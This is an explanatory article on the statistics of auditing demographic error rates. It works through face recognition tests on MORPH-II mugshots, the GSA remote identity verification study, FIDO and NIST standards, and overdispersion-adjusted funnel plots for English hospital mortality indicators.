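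An auditor who wants to claim that all 13 subgroups are close enough doesn't need a Bonferroni correction. If the claim is false, at least one subgroup's gap exceeds the tolerance, and the auditor would make the claim only if that subgroup passed its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Getting every subgroup to pass is harder. If each has an 80% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all 13 will pass only about 5% of the time, even when every true rate is the same. For an 80% chance that all 13 pass, each needs about a 98% chance.

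## Tests of face recognition and identity verification

### The MORPH-II mugshots

Schuckers and colleagues tested their 2023 method on MORPH-II, a collection of police mugshots of repeat offenders taken over five years. They ran an open-source face recognition model on every pair of photographs of the same person and counted how often it failed to match them. There were almost 52,000 comparisons from 13,160 people, and the overall false non-match rate was 2.96%. The single margin, M, was 0.94 percentage points, which gives a band from 2.02% to 3.90%.

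| Category | People | False non-match rate | Gap from overall rate | Single margin | Size-dependent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10,561 | 2.41% | −0.55 points | 0.94 points | 0.15 points |
| White | 2,599 | 5.30% | +2.34 points | 0.94 points | 0.64 points |
| Male | 11,086 | 2.47% | −0.49 points | 0.94 points | 0.13 points |
| Female | 2,074 | 5.66% | +2.70 points | 0.94 points | 0.73 points |
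| Aged 17–30 | 6,163 | 3.47% | +0.51 points | 0.94 points | 0.34 points |
| Aged 31–45 | 4,657 | 2.58% | −0.38 points | 0.94 points | 0.41 points |
| Aged 45 and over | 2,340 | 2.42% | −0.54 points | 0.94 points | 0.67 points |

The single margin flags only white and female subjects for high error rates. The model failed white subjects 2.89 points more often than Black subjects, and because these are the only two race categories, the part-of-the-whole correction would flag both or neither. From the single margin's flags, a reader could easily conclude that the model performs normally on Black and male subjects.

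The margin flags white subjects but not Black subjects because the groups differ in size. Black subjects account for 81% of the comparisons, so the overall rate differs from theirs by only about a fifth of the 2.89-point gap, and from the white subjects' rate by about four-fifths. A margin of 0.94 points therefore flags white subjects when the two groups differ by 1.2 points, but flags Black subjects only when they differ by 4.9. The corresponding differences are 1.1 points for women and 6.1 points for men.

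The last column of the table is a new calculation that uses the part-of-the-whole correction and a Bonferroni multiplier for seven categories. It also needs a design effect, because each person supplied about four comparisons on average. The paper doesn't report one, but its margins imply it. For gender alone, the 95th percentile of the largest distance was 0.78 points, and nearly all of that comes from women, who are the smaller group and have the higher rate. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.40 points for women, whereas 7,927 independent comparisons would give 0.26. The design effect is the square of the ratio of these standard errors, about 2.4, and the margin for race implies the same figure. The rates for white, Black, female and male subjects are all outside the resulting limits, and each is almost ten standard errors from the overall rate.

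Subjects aged 17 to 30 also fall outside, by about four standard errors. The single margin doesn't flag them because the data for women determine its width. M is 0.90 points for gender alone, 0.55 for age alone and 0.94 for all seven categories together. When Schuckers and colleagues analysed age separately with the ratio version, they found a higher rate for the youngest group. Their band for that test ran from 2.54% to 3.19%, which also excludes the oldest group, at 2.42%, although they don't mention this.

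These results are not good evidence about commercial face recognition. Schuckers and colleagues set a threshold at which the model accepts one in ten comparisons between different people, which is too many for any access system. A stricter threshold would raise the false non-match rate and might change which groups have the most errors. They also give rates for one demographic at a time, so it is unclear whether the high rates for white subjects and for women come partly from the same people.

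### The General Services Administration study

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service. It once told FedScoop that it would not use facial recognition for access to benefits until rigorous review showed that it could do so equitably. It later began a study of remote identity verification with researchers at Clarkson University. In this kind of check, a person photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and software decides whether the document is genuine and whether the two faces match.

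Recruitment ran from August 2023 to April 2024, through colleges, nonprofits, word of mouth, social media and survey panels. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* explains that the target of 4,000 would allow equal representation of five racial and ethnic groups, with about 800 people in each. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, reported results for the 3,991 people who finished.

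GSA had bought 11 identity-proofing products, and five fitted the study's timetable and software. Fatima and colleagues call them Dingo, Hedgehog, Wombat, Marmot and Badger. Participants used their own phones, wherever they happened to be, and went through the photographs once for each system, in random order. GSA removed as much of the vendors' branding as it could and didn't tell participants whether they had passed.

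The study measured the false negative rate, the share of genuine users that a system rejected for any reason. A rejection could result from a poor photograph, the document check, the face match or the liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. These rates are therefore not comparable with those from tests of face-matching software alone, which usually use stored photographs.

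Participants reported their own demographic details, which Fatima and colleagues sorted into 13 categories: five for race and ethnicity, two for gender, three for age and three for skin tone. Participants chose their skin tone from the ten shades of the Monk scale, and the researchers grouped the shades as 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10, from lightest to darkest. Too few people reported their gender as "Other" for the researchers to analyse that group. The researchers calculated one margin per system with the 2023 method and called a system "inequitable" for a demographic if any of that demographic's categories fell outside the band.

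| System | False negative rate | Margin | Band | Categories outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 points | 6.0% to 15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 points | 6.4% to 22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 points | 9.7% to 19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander (low) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 points | 10.3% to 21.3% | Black (high), skin tones 7–10 (high) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 points | 44.9% to 61.3% | None |

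Hedgehog's upper limit should be 53.1 + 8.2 = 61.3%, but the paper prints 63.1%, apparently with two digits swapped. This matters when checking Hedgehog's categories against the printed band, because Fatima and colleagues say that Hedgehog's rate for the darkest skin tones was close to the upper limit.

Dingo's two flags probably cover largely the same people, since many participants with the darkest skin tones will also have reported being Black. Both flags are strong evidence of a real difference, because Dingo's band is much wider than it needed to be.

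### Dingo's margin against size-dependent limits

There were 576 people in the darkest skin-tone group. At Dingo's overall rate of 15.8%, the standard error for a group of that size is √(0.158 × 0.842/576), or 1.52 points. For a subgroup of 2,000, about half of the sample, it is 0.82 points. The table compares the study's margin with two kinds of size-dependent margin:

| Margin for Dingo | 576 people | 2,000 people |
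|---|---|---|
| Single margin from the study | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Simple 95% margin | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Bonferroni for 13 categories, part-of-the-whole correction | 4.1 points | 1.7 points |

For the 576 people, the single margin is about a third wider than the Bonferroni margin. Their rate was above 21.3%, at least 3.9 corrected standard errors from the overall rate, so it would be outside any of these limits.

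For the subgroup of 2,000, the single margin is more than three times too wide. With an overall rate of 15.8%, a rate of 19% in this subgroup would mean a rate of about 12.6% for everyone else. That 6.4-point difference is more than five standard errors for two halves of a sample this large, yet the subgroup would pass. If women made up half of the participants, Dingo could have rejected 21% of one sex and 11% of the other without either group being flagged.

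The darkest skin-tone group does not seem to have set the margin. Fatima and colleagues name it as a relatively small category that widened the band, but its 576 people would produce a margin of only about four percentage points. If a single category determined the width, the margins for Dingo, Marmot and Wombat each imply a category of about 220 to 260 people. A category that small would also have offset part of the benefit of GSA's recruiting racial groups of equal size. With 800 people in a group and Marmot's error rate of 10.5%, a Bonferroni margin would be about 2.8 points, but the study judged every group by a margin of 4.5.

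Badger's margin is harder to explain. Its overall error rate is almost the same as Wombat's, and most of the participants must be the same, but its margin is 60% wider. The same backward calculation suggests a category of only about 100 people. Fatima and colleagues removed some subjects from some vendors' results, so Badger may have had less data, or a small category may have had a high error rate that widened the band further.

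### What it took to count as equitable

Badger's wide margin made it easier for it to count as equitable. A category with a false negative rate of 20% would be flagged for Wombat or Marmot, but not for Badger. If the two sexes were equally represented, Badger could have rejected 22% of one and 7% of the other and still counted as equitable.

News reports treated the absence of flagged groups as evidence that error rates were similar. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* reported that Marmot and Badger "returned similar results across all demographic groups", and Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) described two products as equitable across all demographics. The bands don't support that conclusion, because Marmot's would allow one category to fail 6% of the time and another 15% without either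 being flagged. To show that the rates were similar, the study would have needed an equivalence test with a tolerance chosen in advance.

GSA described the method more cautiously before the results came out. It wrote that a group's rejection rate significantly above or below the average "suggests there might be bias in the process". It did not guarantee anything about groups inside the band.

Hedgehog shows a different gap in the definition. It rejected about 2,100 of the 3,991 genuine users, but none of the 13 categories was outside its band, so it was equitable by the paper's rule. Fatima and colleagues evidently didn't want to call it that. In their abstract, they count two systems as equitable and two as inequitable, and leave Hedgehog out of both counts as a poor performer. This was sensible, but it required a judgement beyond checking the bands.

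The band is centred on the overall rate, however high that is, and it is wider when that rate is closer to 50%. At Marmot's error rate, the standard error for 576 people is 1.3 points, and at Hedgehog's it is 2.1. A larger gap between groups can therefore go undetected in a system that fails half of its users than in one that fails a tenth of them.

An auditor can address this by setting a separate ceiling on the overall error rate. *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) sets such a ceiling for products certified by the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login and identity-checking products. For face verification against a photograph of a document, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for the false rejection rate must be below 7%. At the higher certification level, the limit is 5% if the system reads the face image electronically from the document's chip. FIDO's rate excludes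 the document check that GSA's study included, so the five systems might have lower error rates under FIDO's rules than the 10.5% to 53.1% in that study. Hedgehog's rate would still be far above the limit.

Under the FIDO rule, a small test makes passing harder because it raises the upper end of the confidence interval. FIDO's document notes that vendors will aim for error rates well below the limit in case of an unlucky test, and a certifier should want them to have that incentive.

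### Dropouts and five tests of the same people

The results cover only people who completed the checks for all five systems. Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that those who gave up may have been less comfortable with the technology, so the actual false negative rates may be higher than the published ones.

Dropouts can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a true false negative rate of 20%. In the first, everyone finishes, and the study records 200 failures in 1,000. In the second, half of the 200 people whom the system would reject get frustrated with the camera and leave, so the study records 100 failures among 900 people, or 11.1%. The groups now appear to differ by almost nine points, and the group that found the system more frustrating looks better served. Dropouts could also hide a real difference. Margins of error don't account for this,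 because resampling the people who finished gives no information about those who left.

A participant who gave up on one system also disappeared from the results of the other four. An especially frustrating product could therefore improve its competitors' figures, and because the order was random, the loss would be spread fairly evenly among them. A better analysis would include partial results and compare dropout rates across the 13 categories. GSA could also have reported how many people abandoned each system, since giving up is a failure from the user's point of view.

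Testing five systems on 13 categories each makes 65 comparisons, but the method accounts for only the 13 within each system. If each system had a 5% chance of at least one false flag and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one across all five would be 23%. Fatima and colleagues used the 97.5th percentile of the largest distance, which aims for a 2.5% chance per system and lowers the overall chance to 12%.

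The three flags are not marginal, though. A Bonferroni correction for all 65 comparisons would widen the band to about 3.36 standard errors on either side of the overall rate, and Dingo's darkest skin-tone group was at least 3.9 standard errors away. Wombat's Asian American and Pacific Islander participants would still be flagged if close to the planned 800 took part.

The five tests weren't independent either, because the same people took all of them. Someone with a scratched phone camera or a worn driving licence could easily fail several systems. If such problems happened to be common among the 576 people with the darkest skin tones, the group's error rate would rise for every vendor. Fatima and colleagues note that Dingo's rate for this group exceeded the upper limit and that the rates for Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger were close to it. These four results are weaker evidence of a pattern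 than four results from separate samples would be.

GSA could have made better use of the repeated testing by counting how many of the five systems rejected each person, then comparing the average count between groups. This would have needed only 13 comparisons and would have shown whether the darkest skin-tone group was rejected more often overall. It would not have separated the effect of skin tone from the effects of phones or documents, but GSA had recorded each phone's camera resolution and operating system and planned to examine whether newer phones led to fewer rejections.

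### Objections and the missing final report

Jay Meier, an executive at the face verification company FaceTec, criticised the study in Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*. Meier said that GSA "is not a testing authority" and that, instead of testing companies that make the biometric technology, it had tested companies that assemble identity-checking services, which often buy their face matching from others. Meier also argued that two-dimensional face recognition is inherently biased, while "3D systems don't exhibit bias".

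The complaint about assembled services is partly fair, because the published results don't show whether Dingo's face matching, document check or camera software rejected more Black participants. But GSA wanted to know how a complete service would treat the public, and a rejected user has the same problem whichever component is responsible. As for expertise, the researchers who did the analysis work on biometric testing and had published the method beforehand. The article gives no evidence for Meier's claim about 3D systems, and supporting it would require a test of the same kind with tighter limits.

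Biometric Update adds that, of the six companies GSA had named as possible participants, only Incode had submitted an algorithm to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for its one-to-one face recognition tests. Fatima and colleagues say that three of the five systems used algorithms that NIST had tested. Both statements can be true if some of the companies licensed another firm's algorithm, which would fit Meier's description of the industry.

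Some of the limitations that Fatima and colleagues list are more serious than Meier's objections. Recruitment concentrated on race and ethnicity, so group sizes were uneven in the other categories. The paper also doesn't report how often each system accepted impostors, although the study included some known fraudulent attempts as a check that vendors hadn't tuned their systems to let everyone through. A system that accepted everybody would have a false negative rate of 0% in every category, so Marmot may have the lowest rate because it is the best system or because it is the least strict.

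Fatima and colleagues also defend the best system's rate of 10.5%. They point out that in-person checks are less convenient and that checks based on a name, birth date and social security number are more open to fraud. This is a reasonable argument for using such a system with a fallback, but not for making it the only way to claim a benefit.

GSA called these results preliminary and promised a full, peer-reviewed report in 2025, with a statistical analysis of every step. No such report seems to have appeared by December 2026, and GSA's page about the study, now archived, still lists 2025 as the release date. Without that analysis, the likely cause of Dingo's gap remains unknown. If the document check was responsible, the remedy might involve particular states' driving licences, and better face matching would not help.

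### What standards and newer tests ask for

In October 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 19795-10, a standard on how the performance of biometric systems varies across demographic groups. It sets requirements for estimating and reporting differences in error rates, failures to enrol and processing times, whether the test uses stored images, volunteers or a system already in service. The abstract from ISO (2024) includes "stating statistical uncertainty estimates" in the standard's scope but names no method. A tester could state uncertainty with a confidence interval for each group or with a band around the overall rate. ISO already lists the standard as due for revision.

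NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, measures how much each face recognition algorithm's errors vary between groups. For false non-matches, it compares people by region of birth and gives each algorithm's best and worst rates, the ratio between them, the ratio of the worst rate to the average, and a Gini coefficient, which is a measure of inequality. For false matches, it compares 50 groups formed from five regions, five age bands and two sexes. The page describes no margins of error or limits for these measures. According to Fatima and colleagues, NIST's fuller reports do include confidence intervals calculated by bootstrapping.

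The ratio of the worst error rate to the best needs some allowance for chance, because it is calculated from the two most extreme groups. If an algorithm had the same true error rate in 50 groups, with 30 expected errors in each, the worst observed rate would typically be more than double the best. With 300 expected errors in each, it would still be around 1.3 times the best. NIST's tests are very large, so chance probably explains little of the biggest ratios, but it could affect the ranking of algorithms with similar ratios. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that the disparities persisted in the latest results.

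A fixed tolerance has the opposite weakness to the single margin. *Position* (2026), a paper on software that estimates age from faces, reports that NIST's current digital identity guidelines require a false non-match rate below 5% and do not allow any demographic group's error rate to be more than 25% worse than the overall population's. Nextgov/FCW reported that the final guidelines dropped the mentions of equity found in earlier drafts, but a numerical limit of this kind can serve much of the same purpose.

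With an overall rate of 5%, the 25% rule sets the limit for each group at 6.25%. If a tester applies it directly to observed rates, a group of 200 people whose true rate is 5% will exceed the limit about one time in five, and a group of 2,000 about one time in 200. The rule therefore flags small groups too readily, whereas the single margin makes large groups too hard to flag. The 25% rule works better as a tolerance for an equivalence test.

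Applied to the GSA systems, the rule would lower the upper limit from 15.0% to 13.1% for Marmot and from 22.2% to 17.9% for Badger, but raise it from 61.3% to 66.4% for Hedgehog. The separate 5% ceiling would exclude Hedgehog if its face matching alone failed anywhere near as often as the whole process did.

According to FIDO Alliance's *Bias in biometrics*, FIDO also assesses face verification systems by skin tone, age and gender. Its basic error-rate test requires 25 subjects at the lower level and 100 at the higher. That may be enough to enforce a limit on the overall error rate, particularly if each person makes many attempts, but it is a small sample for comparing groups. If 100 people were divided equally into three skin-tone groups and made one attempt each, the simple 95% margin of error for a group would be more than seven percentage points at an overall rate of 5%. A group would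 have to fail at least two and a half times as often as the average to fall outside the band. More attempts per person would narrow the margin only to a limited extent.

Some researchers now avoid the shortage of volunteers by generating faces. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) measures error rates on synthetic faces from several ancestry groups and checks the results against three collections of real faces. It gives a 95% confidence interval for every combination of recognition system, group and image condition, rather than a band around the overall rate. Synthetic faces allow groups of equal size, but the intervals reflect only the variation between generated faces. If the generator produces less varied faces for one group than for another, a larger sample will not reveal the difference, so the comparison with real faces is important.

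National identity schemes are at an earlier stage. In Britain, companies can have their digital identity services certified against a government trust framework. *Using data to improve inclusion in certified digital identity services* (2025), a government blog post, reported that certified services were inconsistent in how they assessed possible bias in their biometric technology, and that version 0.4 of the framework added more specific testing requirements. The government's *Inclusion monitoring report findings 2025* found that, among organisations that offered biometrics, 41% of services recorded accuracy rates for different demographic groups, up from 30% a year earlier. McConvey (2026), in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag*, still lists demographic testing among the gaps found by the government's digital identity office. Services that keep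 no such records cannot apply a margin-of-error band to subgroup rates, and their figures would not show that a group was badly served.

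## Hospital data: when most institutions fall outside the limits

English hospitals have outcome records for millions of patients, unlike many identity-checking services. Such large samples make real differences easy to detect, but they can also put most hospitals outside the limits.

### Bypass surgery and readmissions

In 2005, Spiegelhalter drew funnel plots of several measures used to judge English health services. One showed deaths within 30 days of coronary bypass surgery at 25 hospitals in 2002–03. Five hospitals lay between the 95% and 99.8% limits, which he called a warning, and one lay beyond the 99.8% limits, which he called an alarm. Chance alone would put one or two of the 25 outside the 95% limits, and would put six or more there only about one time in 800, so some of these hospitals probably differed from the rest. The other 19 were within the 95% limits, and six is a manageable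 number to investigate.

About 5.5% of patients had an emergency readmission within 30 days of discharge. In this plot, by contrast, most hospitals were outside the 99.8% limits, where chance would put one in 500. Spiegelhalter pointed out that calling most institutions abnormal is close to a contradiction in terms. In 2003, the Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate, used a similar method to sort hospitals into five bands. This put too many hospitals in the best and worst bands for readmissions, and the bands counted towards each hospital's published star rating.

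Statisticians call this overdispersion, which means that the institutions vary more than sampling error alone would make them.

### Why more data makes it worse

Ten invented hospitals have 40,000 patients each and an overall readmission rate of 5.5%. Their individual rates are 4.6%, 4.9%, 5.1%, 5.2%, 5.4%, 5.5%, 5.6%, 5.8%, 6.0% and 6.9%. The standard error for 40,000 patients is 0.11 percentage points, so the 99.8% limits are 5.15% and 5.85%, and five hospitals fall outside them. If the hospitals had the same rates but only 1,000 patients each, all ten would be inside even the 95% limits.

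The limits assume that every hospital has the same true rate, which is never exactly right. For example, one hospital may have frailer patients, and another may be quicker to readmit people as a precaution. In a small sample, sampling error is much larger than these differences. As the sample grows, the limits narrow around the overall rate but the differences stay the same size, so eventually almost every hospital falls outside the limits.

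Spiegelhalter and colleagues list four sources of overdispersion. A very large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. The measure may mostly reflect policy, such as how readily a hospital admits people, rather than events subject to chance. The adjustment for differences between patients may be poor. Some hospitals may really give better care than others. A funnel plot cannot separate these causes, and a regulator is looking only for the last. The reverse, underdispersion, can occur when institutions control a figure closely and all aim for the same target.

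### Changing the measure or the comparison

The simplest response is to drop the indicator. It may be a poor guide to which hospitals need attention if nobody understands why they differ so much on it. Spiegelhalter accepted that some indicators matter too much to the public to drop.

When the cause is known, better risk adjustment deals with it. Lenz and Oberski (2017), in *A test for monitoring under- and overtreatment in Dutch hospitals*, compared how often 89 hospitals treated each of 2,357 diagnoses, using insurance claims for 1.8 million patients. Hospitals outside the limits were asked for explanations, some of which led to changes in the analysis. For example, similar patients sometimes had different diagnoses at different hospitals, so the analysts combined those diagnoses. This is a sensible use of flags, although only flagged hospitals have a reason to offer explanations. The adjustment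 for English readmissions was already complex, and Spiegelhalter doubted that refining it would help.

He also tried drawing a separate plot for each of five types of hospital trust, to compare like with like. Specialist trusts were clearly unusual. The Christie, a cancer hospital, and the Walton Centre, a neurology centre, had the lowest rates, at 2.2% and 3.0%. Birmingham Women's, which may have had a deliberate open-door policy, had the highest, at 8.1%. But the hospitals within each type still varied far too much, and the bands hardly changed.

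Another option is to replace the single overall rate with a target range. Spiegelhalter used 5% to 6% for readmissions and flagged a hospital only if its rate was too far outside that range to be explained by chance. For a hospital with 40,000 patients, the 99.8% limits become about 4.7% and 6.4%, and only two of the ten invented hospitals, at 4.6% and 6.9%, fall outside them. The range is easy to explain, but somebody has to choose it. For large hospitals, the 95% and 99.8% limits are also only about 0.13 percentage points apart, which leaves little room for a warning level between them, and Spiegelhalter found few hospitals there.

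A change over time may be easier to judge than a level. Teenage pregnancy rates in English health authorities in 2000–01 were badly overdispersed, even among authorities with few expected pregnancies. But the government wanted a 15% reduction between 1998 and 2001, so the official indicator was the change in each authority's rate, and these changes showed no overdispersion. Local conditions that keep a rate high year after year largely cancel out when an authority is compared with its own past. However, an authority with a persistently high rate, such as Lambeth or Southwark, does not stand out as long as it improves at the usual pace.

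### Two ways to widen the limits

If the excess variation remains, the analyst can estimate it and widen the limits to match. The calculation starts with each hospital's distance from the overall rate p, measured in standard errors (s):

d = (hospital's rate − p)/s

If sampling error were the only source of variation, the average of d² would be about 1. The multiplicative method uses the actual average, φ, as a measure of overdispersion. For G hospitals,

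φ = Σd²/G

and the limits become p ± zs√φ. This multiplies every hospital's variance by φ, just as the design effect does for repeated attempts by the same people. If φ is 4, the limits are twice as wide and 40,000 patients count as 10,000.

The additive method instead assumes that each hospital has its own true rate, and that these true rates vary around the overall rate with a variance of τ². A hospital's observed rate then varies for two reasons, and the variances add up:

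p ± z√(s² + τ²)

Spiegelhalter and colleagues estimate τ² from φ and the weights w = 1/s²:

τ² = (Gφ − (G − 1))/(Σw − Σw²/Σw)

If this comes out negative, they set τ² to zero, which restores the ordinary limits.

Extreme hospitals could inflate both estimates, making those hospitals harder to detect. To prevent this, the analyst first Winsorises the distances, which means pulling the most extreme values in to a chosen percentile. With a 10% rule, the highest tenth of the distances are set to the 90th percentile and the lowest tenth to the 10th. This keeps every hospital in the calculation while limiting how much any one of them can affect the result.

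Among the ten invented hospitals, this means treating 4.6% as 4.9% and 6.9% as 6.0% while estimating the spread. The result is φ = 12.2 and τ = 0.40 percentage points. These are the 99.8% margins for hospitals of different sizes:

| Patients | Ordinary margin | Multiplicative margin | Additive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.23 points | 7.77 points | 2.55 points |
| 10,000 | 0.70 points | 2.46 points | 1.43 points |
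| 40,000 | 0.35 points | 1.23 points | 1.29 points |
| 160,000 | 0.18 points | 0.61 points | 1.26 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 points | 0.25 points | 1.25 points |

The two adjusted margins nearly agree at 40,000 patients because the data came from hospitals of that size. Above that size, the multiplicative margin still halves whenever the number of patients quadruples, but the additive margin levels off at about 1.25 points (3.09 times τ) because adding patients does not reduce the differences between the hospitals' true rates. For small hospitals, the additive margin is not much wider than the ordinary one, while the multiplicative margin at 1,000 patients is larger than the overall rate.

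Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive method. In real data, the spread of rates often stops narrowing among the largest institutions, and hospitals with high rates tend to stay high from year to year, as they would if their true rates differed. The multiplicative method makes more sense when the standard error is too small, for instance because patients' outcomes are not independent.

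The choice between the multiplicative and additive methods can decide whether a hospital is flagged. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted deaths after adult emergency admissions at 168 trusts in the third quarter of 2006, including Mid Staffordshire, whose failings later led to a public inquiry. The multiplicative method doubled the width of the limits and put Mid Staffordshire inside the 99.8% band, while the additive method put it outside.

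### Whether wider limits hide bad hospitals

Widened limits may hide the differences that the regulator wants to find. If poor care is common, it raises τ and widens the limits, so institutions with poor care may fall inside them. Spiegelhalter saw this danger and recommended estimating τ robustly, for example by Winsorising, or using estimates from earlier years.

In the ten-hospital example, the hospital at 6.9% is flagged only with Winsorising. Its rate is 1.4 points above the overall rate, just outside both adjusted margins for its size. Without Winsorising, φ would be 28.8 and τ would be 0.63 points, which would widen the margins to 1.9 and 2.0 points and put the hospital inside both.

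But Winsorising helps only when few hospitals give poor care. If three in ten did, most of them would still count in full towards τ. Using estimates from earlier years prevents a new problem from widening the limits, but not one that already existed in those years. Neither method stops poor care from widening the limits when it is both widespread and long-standing.

The number of hospital trusts flagged for high mortality can depend heavily on the choice of limits. *Stafford Hospital*, an article in the magazine *Significance*, compares two funnel plots of the same data from England's hospital mortality indicator, published in 2012. With exact limits, which allow only for chance, 34 trusts had higher mortality than expected. With limits adjusted for overdispersion, 10 did. The article argues that the health service was "implicitly accepting" large differences between trusts by using the wider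 limits, and that the exact limits remain useful for showing how large those differences are. That seems right. The wider limits are better for choosing which trusts to investigate first, but they don't show that the 24 trusts inside them but outside the exact limits had no problem.

Freemantle, Richardson and colleagues (2013), in *Can we update the Summary Hospital Mortality Index (SHMI)*, tried to reduce the overdispersion by adding deprivation, ethnicity, earlier emergency admissions and other factors to the official list of predictors. Their model, based on 23.4 million admissions, predicted individual deaths very well, but allowing for overdispersion still made the standard errors 3.7 times as large on average. With these wider standard errors, only one of 146 trusts in 2010/11 was more than two standard errors above the mean, and none was more than three.

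They suggest that hospitals may differ little in their outcomes after proper adjustment. Their own results make this hard to accept, because standard errors would not grow almost fourfold if the trusts were nearly alike. A better reading is that the trusts differed a good deal for unknown reasons, and hardly any stood apart from the general spread. The evidence fits better with their more cautious conclusion that such measures can identify only a very small number of potential outliers.

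### How the NHS sets its limits now

The Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) counts deaths in hospital and within 30 days of discharge. NHS England calculates the number of deaths expected at each trust using three years of data and 144 statistical models, one for each group of diagnoses (*SHMI statistical model data*, 2026). The models adjust for age, gender, other illnesses, method and month of admission, year and, for newborns, birthweight.

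The expected number of deaths is not adjusted for deprivation. *Developing a summary hospital mortality index* (2012), the research behind the indicator, found that this adjustment barely changed how hospitals compared. NHS England publishes deprivation figures separately, so readers can consider deprivation without worse outcomes for poorer patients being built into the expected number.

For the control limits, the most detailed account is HSCIC's *Indicator Specification* (2015), from the Health and Social Care Information Centre, which published the indicator at the time. It uses the additive method on a logarithmic scale. With E expected deaths, the limits for the ratio of actual to expected deaths are

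e^(±1.96√(1/E + τ²))

HSCIC originally published two sets of bands, one from exact 99.8% limits and one from these 95% limits, and dropped the exact bands in January 2012. The figures in Oxford University Hospitals' *Learning from deaths Q2* (2025), a paper for the trust's board, still used the 95% limits adjusted for overdispersion. NHS England first included the limits behind the funnel plot in the published data in the May 2026 edition of the *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)*.

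The adjustment matters because trusts are large. The August 2026 edition of the *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* covers 282,000 deaths at 118 trusts, or about 2,400 each. If the 95% limits allowed only for chance, they would be roughly 0.96 and 1.04 for a trust of average size, so a 5% difference in mortality would be enough to flag it.

HSCIC's method estimates τ² after removing the top and bottom 10% of trusts, instead of pulling in their values as Winsorising does. Freemantle and colleagues object that this makes the limits too narrow, because the remaining 80% vary less than the full set even when there are no outliers. They recommend scaling the estimate back up.

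A new calculation suggests the effect is large. It assumes that the trusts are all the same size and follow a single normal distribution, with no outliers. Removing the highest and lowest tenths of trusts leaves 44% of the variance. Limits meant to contain 95% of trusts would then contain about 81%, leaving about 23 of 118 outside. Winsorising without a correction would put about 13 outside, and a correctly scaled estimate about six. NHS England flagged 17 trusts in May 2026, nine high and eight low, and 19 in August. If it still trims as it did in 2015, the method would flag at least that many trusts even if none were outliers.

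Many flags recur from year to year, but under the additive model ordinary trusts also differ persistently from the average. A repeated flag is therefore good evidence that a trust's true ratio is above or below the average, but weaker evidence that it lies outside the normal range.

The analyst's software can also affect the result. In *Building funnel plots in R*, Mainey compares the NHS version, which uses logarithms and trimming, with the health regulator's, which used square roots and Winsorising. Mainey calls both imprecise substitutes for fitting a full model. *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* applies the NHS version to lengths of stay at 54 Arizona hospitals. The number outside the 99% limits falls from 25 to nine, still far more than one in a hundred.

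NHS England treats a flag as a prompt to investigate and warns that a trust in the "as expected" band is not necessarily performing well. In *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)*, it also calls ranking trusts by their ratios inappropriate. Trusts can obtain the patient records behind their own figure and charts of the running gap between actual and expected deaths. NHS England also publishes results by hospital site and diagnosis group, which can help a trust find where the extra deaths occurred.

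In August 2026, NHS England advised caution in interpreting the figures for ten trusts because of missing records or invalid diagnosis codes. Patients without a valid main diagnosis go into a separate model that does not adjust for their other illnesses, so poor coding can distort the expected number of deaths. If the records are sound, the software guide suggests checking for factors missing from the model, then auditing care and reviewing case notes.

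Some reviews happen without a flag. Oxford University Hospitals had a ratio of 0.88 for July 2023 to June 2024, in the "lower than expected" band, but still reviewed all 661 inpatient deaths from one quarter of 2024/25. It gave 301 of them a more detailed review and judged none avoidable. For the national audits of particular treatments, hospitals have separate guidance, the Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership's *Detection and management of outliers* (2017), which covers comparisons between organisations but not individual practitioners.

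### Should an audit of demographic groups widen its limits?

In most audits of demographic groups, widening the limits to account for differences between the groups would be a mistake. This conclusion comes from analysis, since the hospital studies do not address the question.

The additive method treats a certain spread between institutions as normal. A regulator can defend this for hospitals, since they treat different patients and the regulator cannot investigate every hospital. An audit of an identity check, however, is meant to find out whether the system rejects some groups more often than others. The spread between groups may itself be the harm, and adding τ² to the limits would make it easier for a more unequal system to pass.

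The adjustment also fails when there are few groups. Since φ is the average of the squared distances, no group's distance can exceed √G after it is divided by √φ. With three groups, the largest possible value is 1.73, so no group could fall outside 95% limits, which require 1.96, however unusual its error rate. With two groups that make up the whole sample, and the part-of-the-whole correction, each would always be exactly one adjusted standard error from the overall rate. The face recognition model tested on the MORPH-II mugshots failed white subjects more than twice as often as Black subjects, yet this method would flag neither group. The additive method has a slightly lower ceiling for groups of equal size. Winsorising doesn't help, because a tenth of three groups is less than one group.

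In the invented identity check, φ would be 2.6 for the four subgroups. Subgroup C's distance from the overall rate would fall from 2.3 standard errors to 1.4, so C, the only flagged subgroup, would no longer be flagged.

Widening the limits is still legitimate in some cases. The design effect corrects for repeated attempts by the same person, which would otherwise make the sampling error within each group look too small. The auditor can estimate it from individual people's results without using the differences between groups. An additive adjustment could also suit an audit of several hundred test sites or phone models that aims to find the few needing repair.

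Risk adjustment needs similar care. If one group more often has old phones with poor cameras, adjusting for camera quality may help an engineer find the cause. But those users are still rejected more often, and a public service that accepts only good photographs is partly responsible for that. The auditor should publish the unadjusted rates alongside any adjusted ones.

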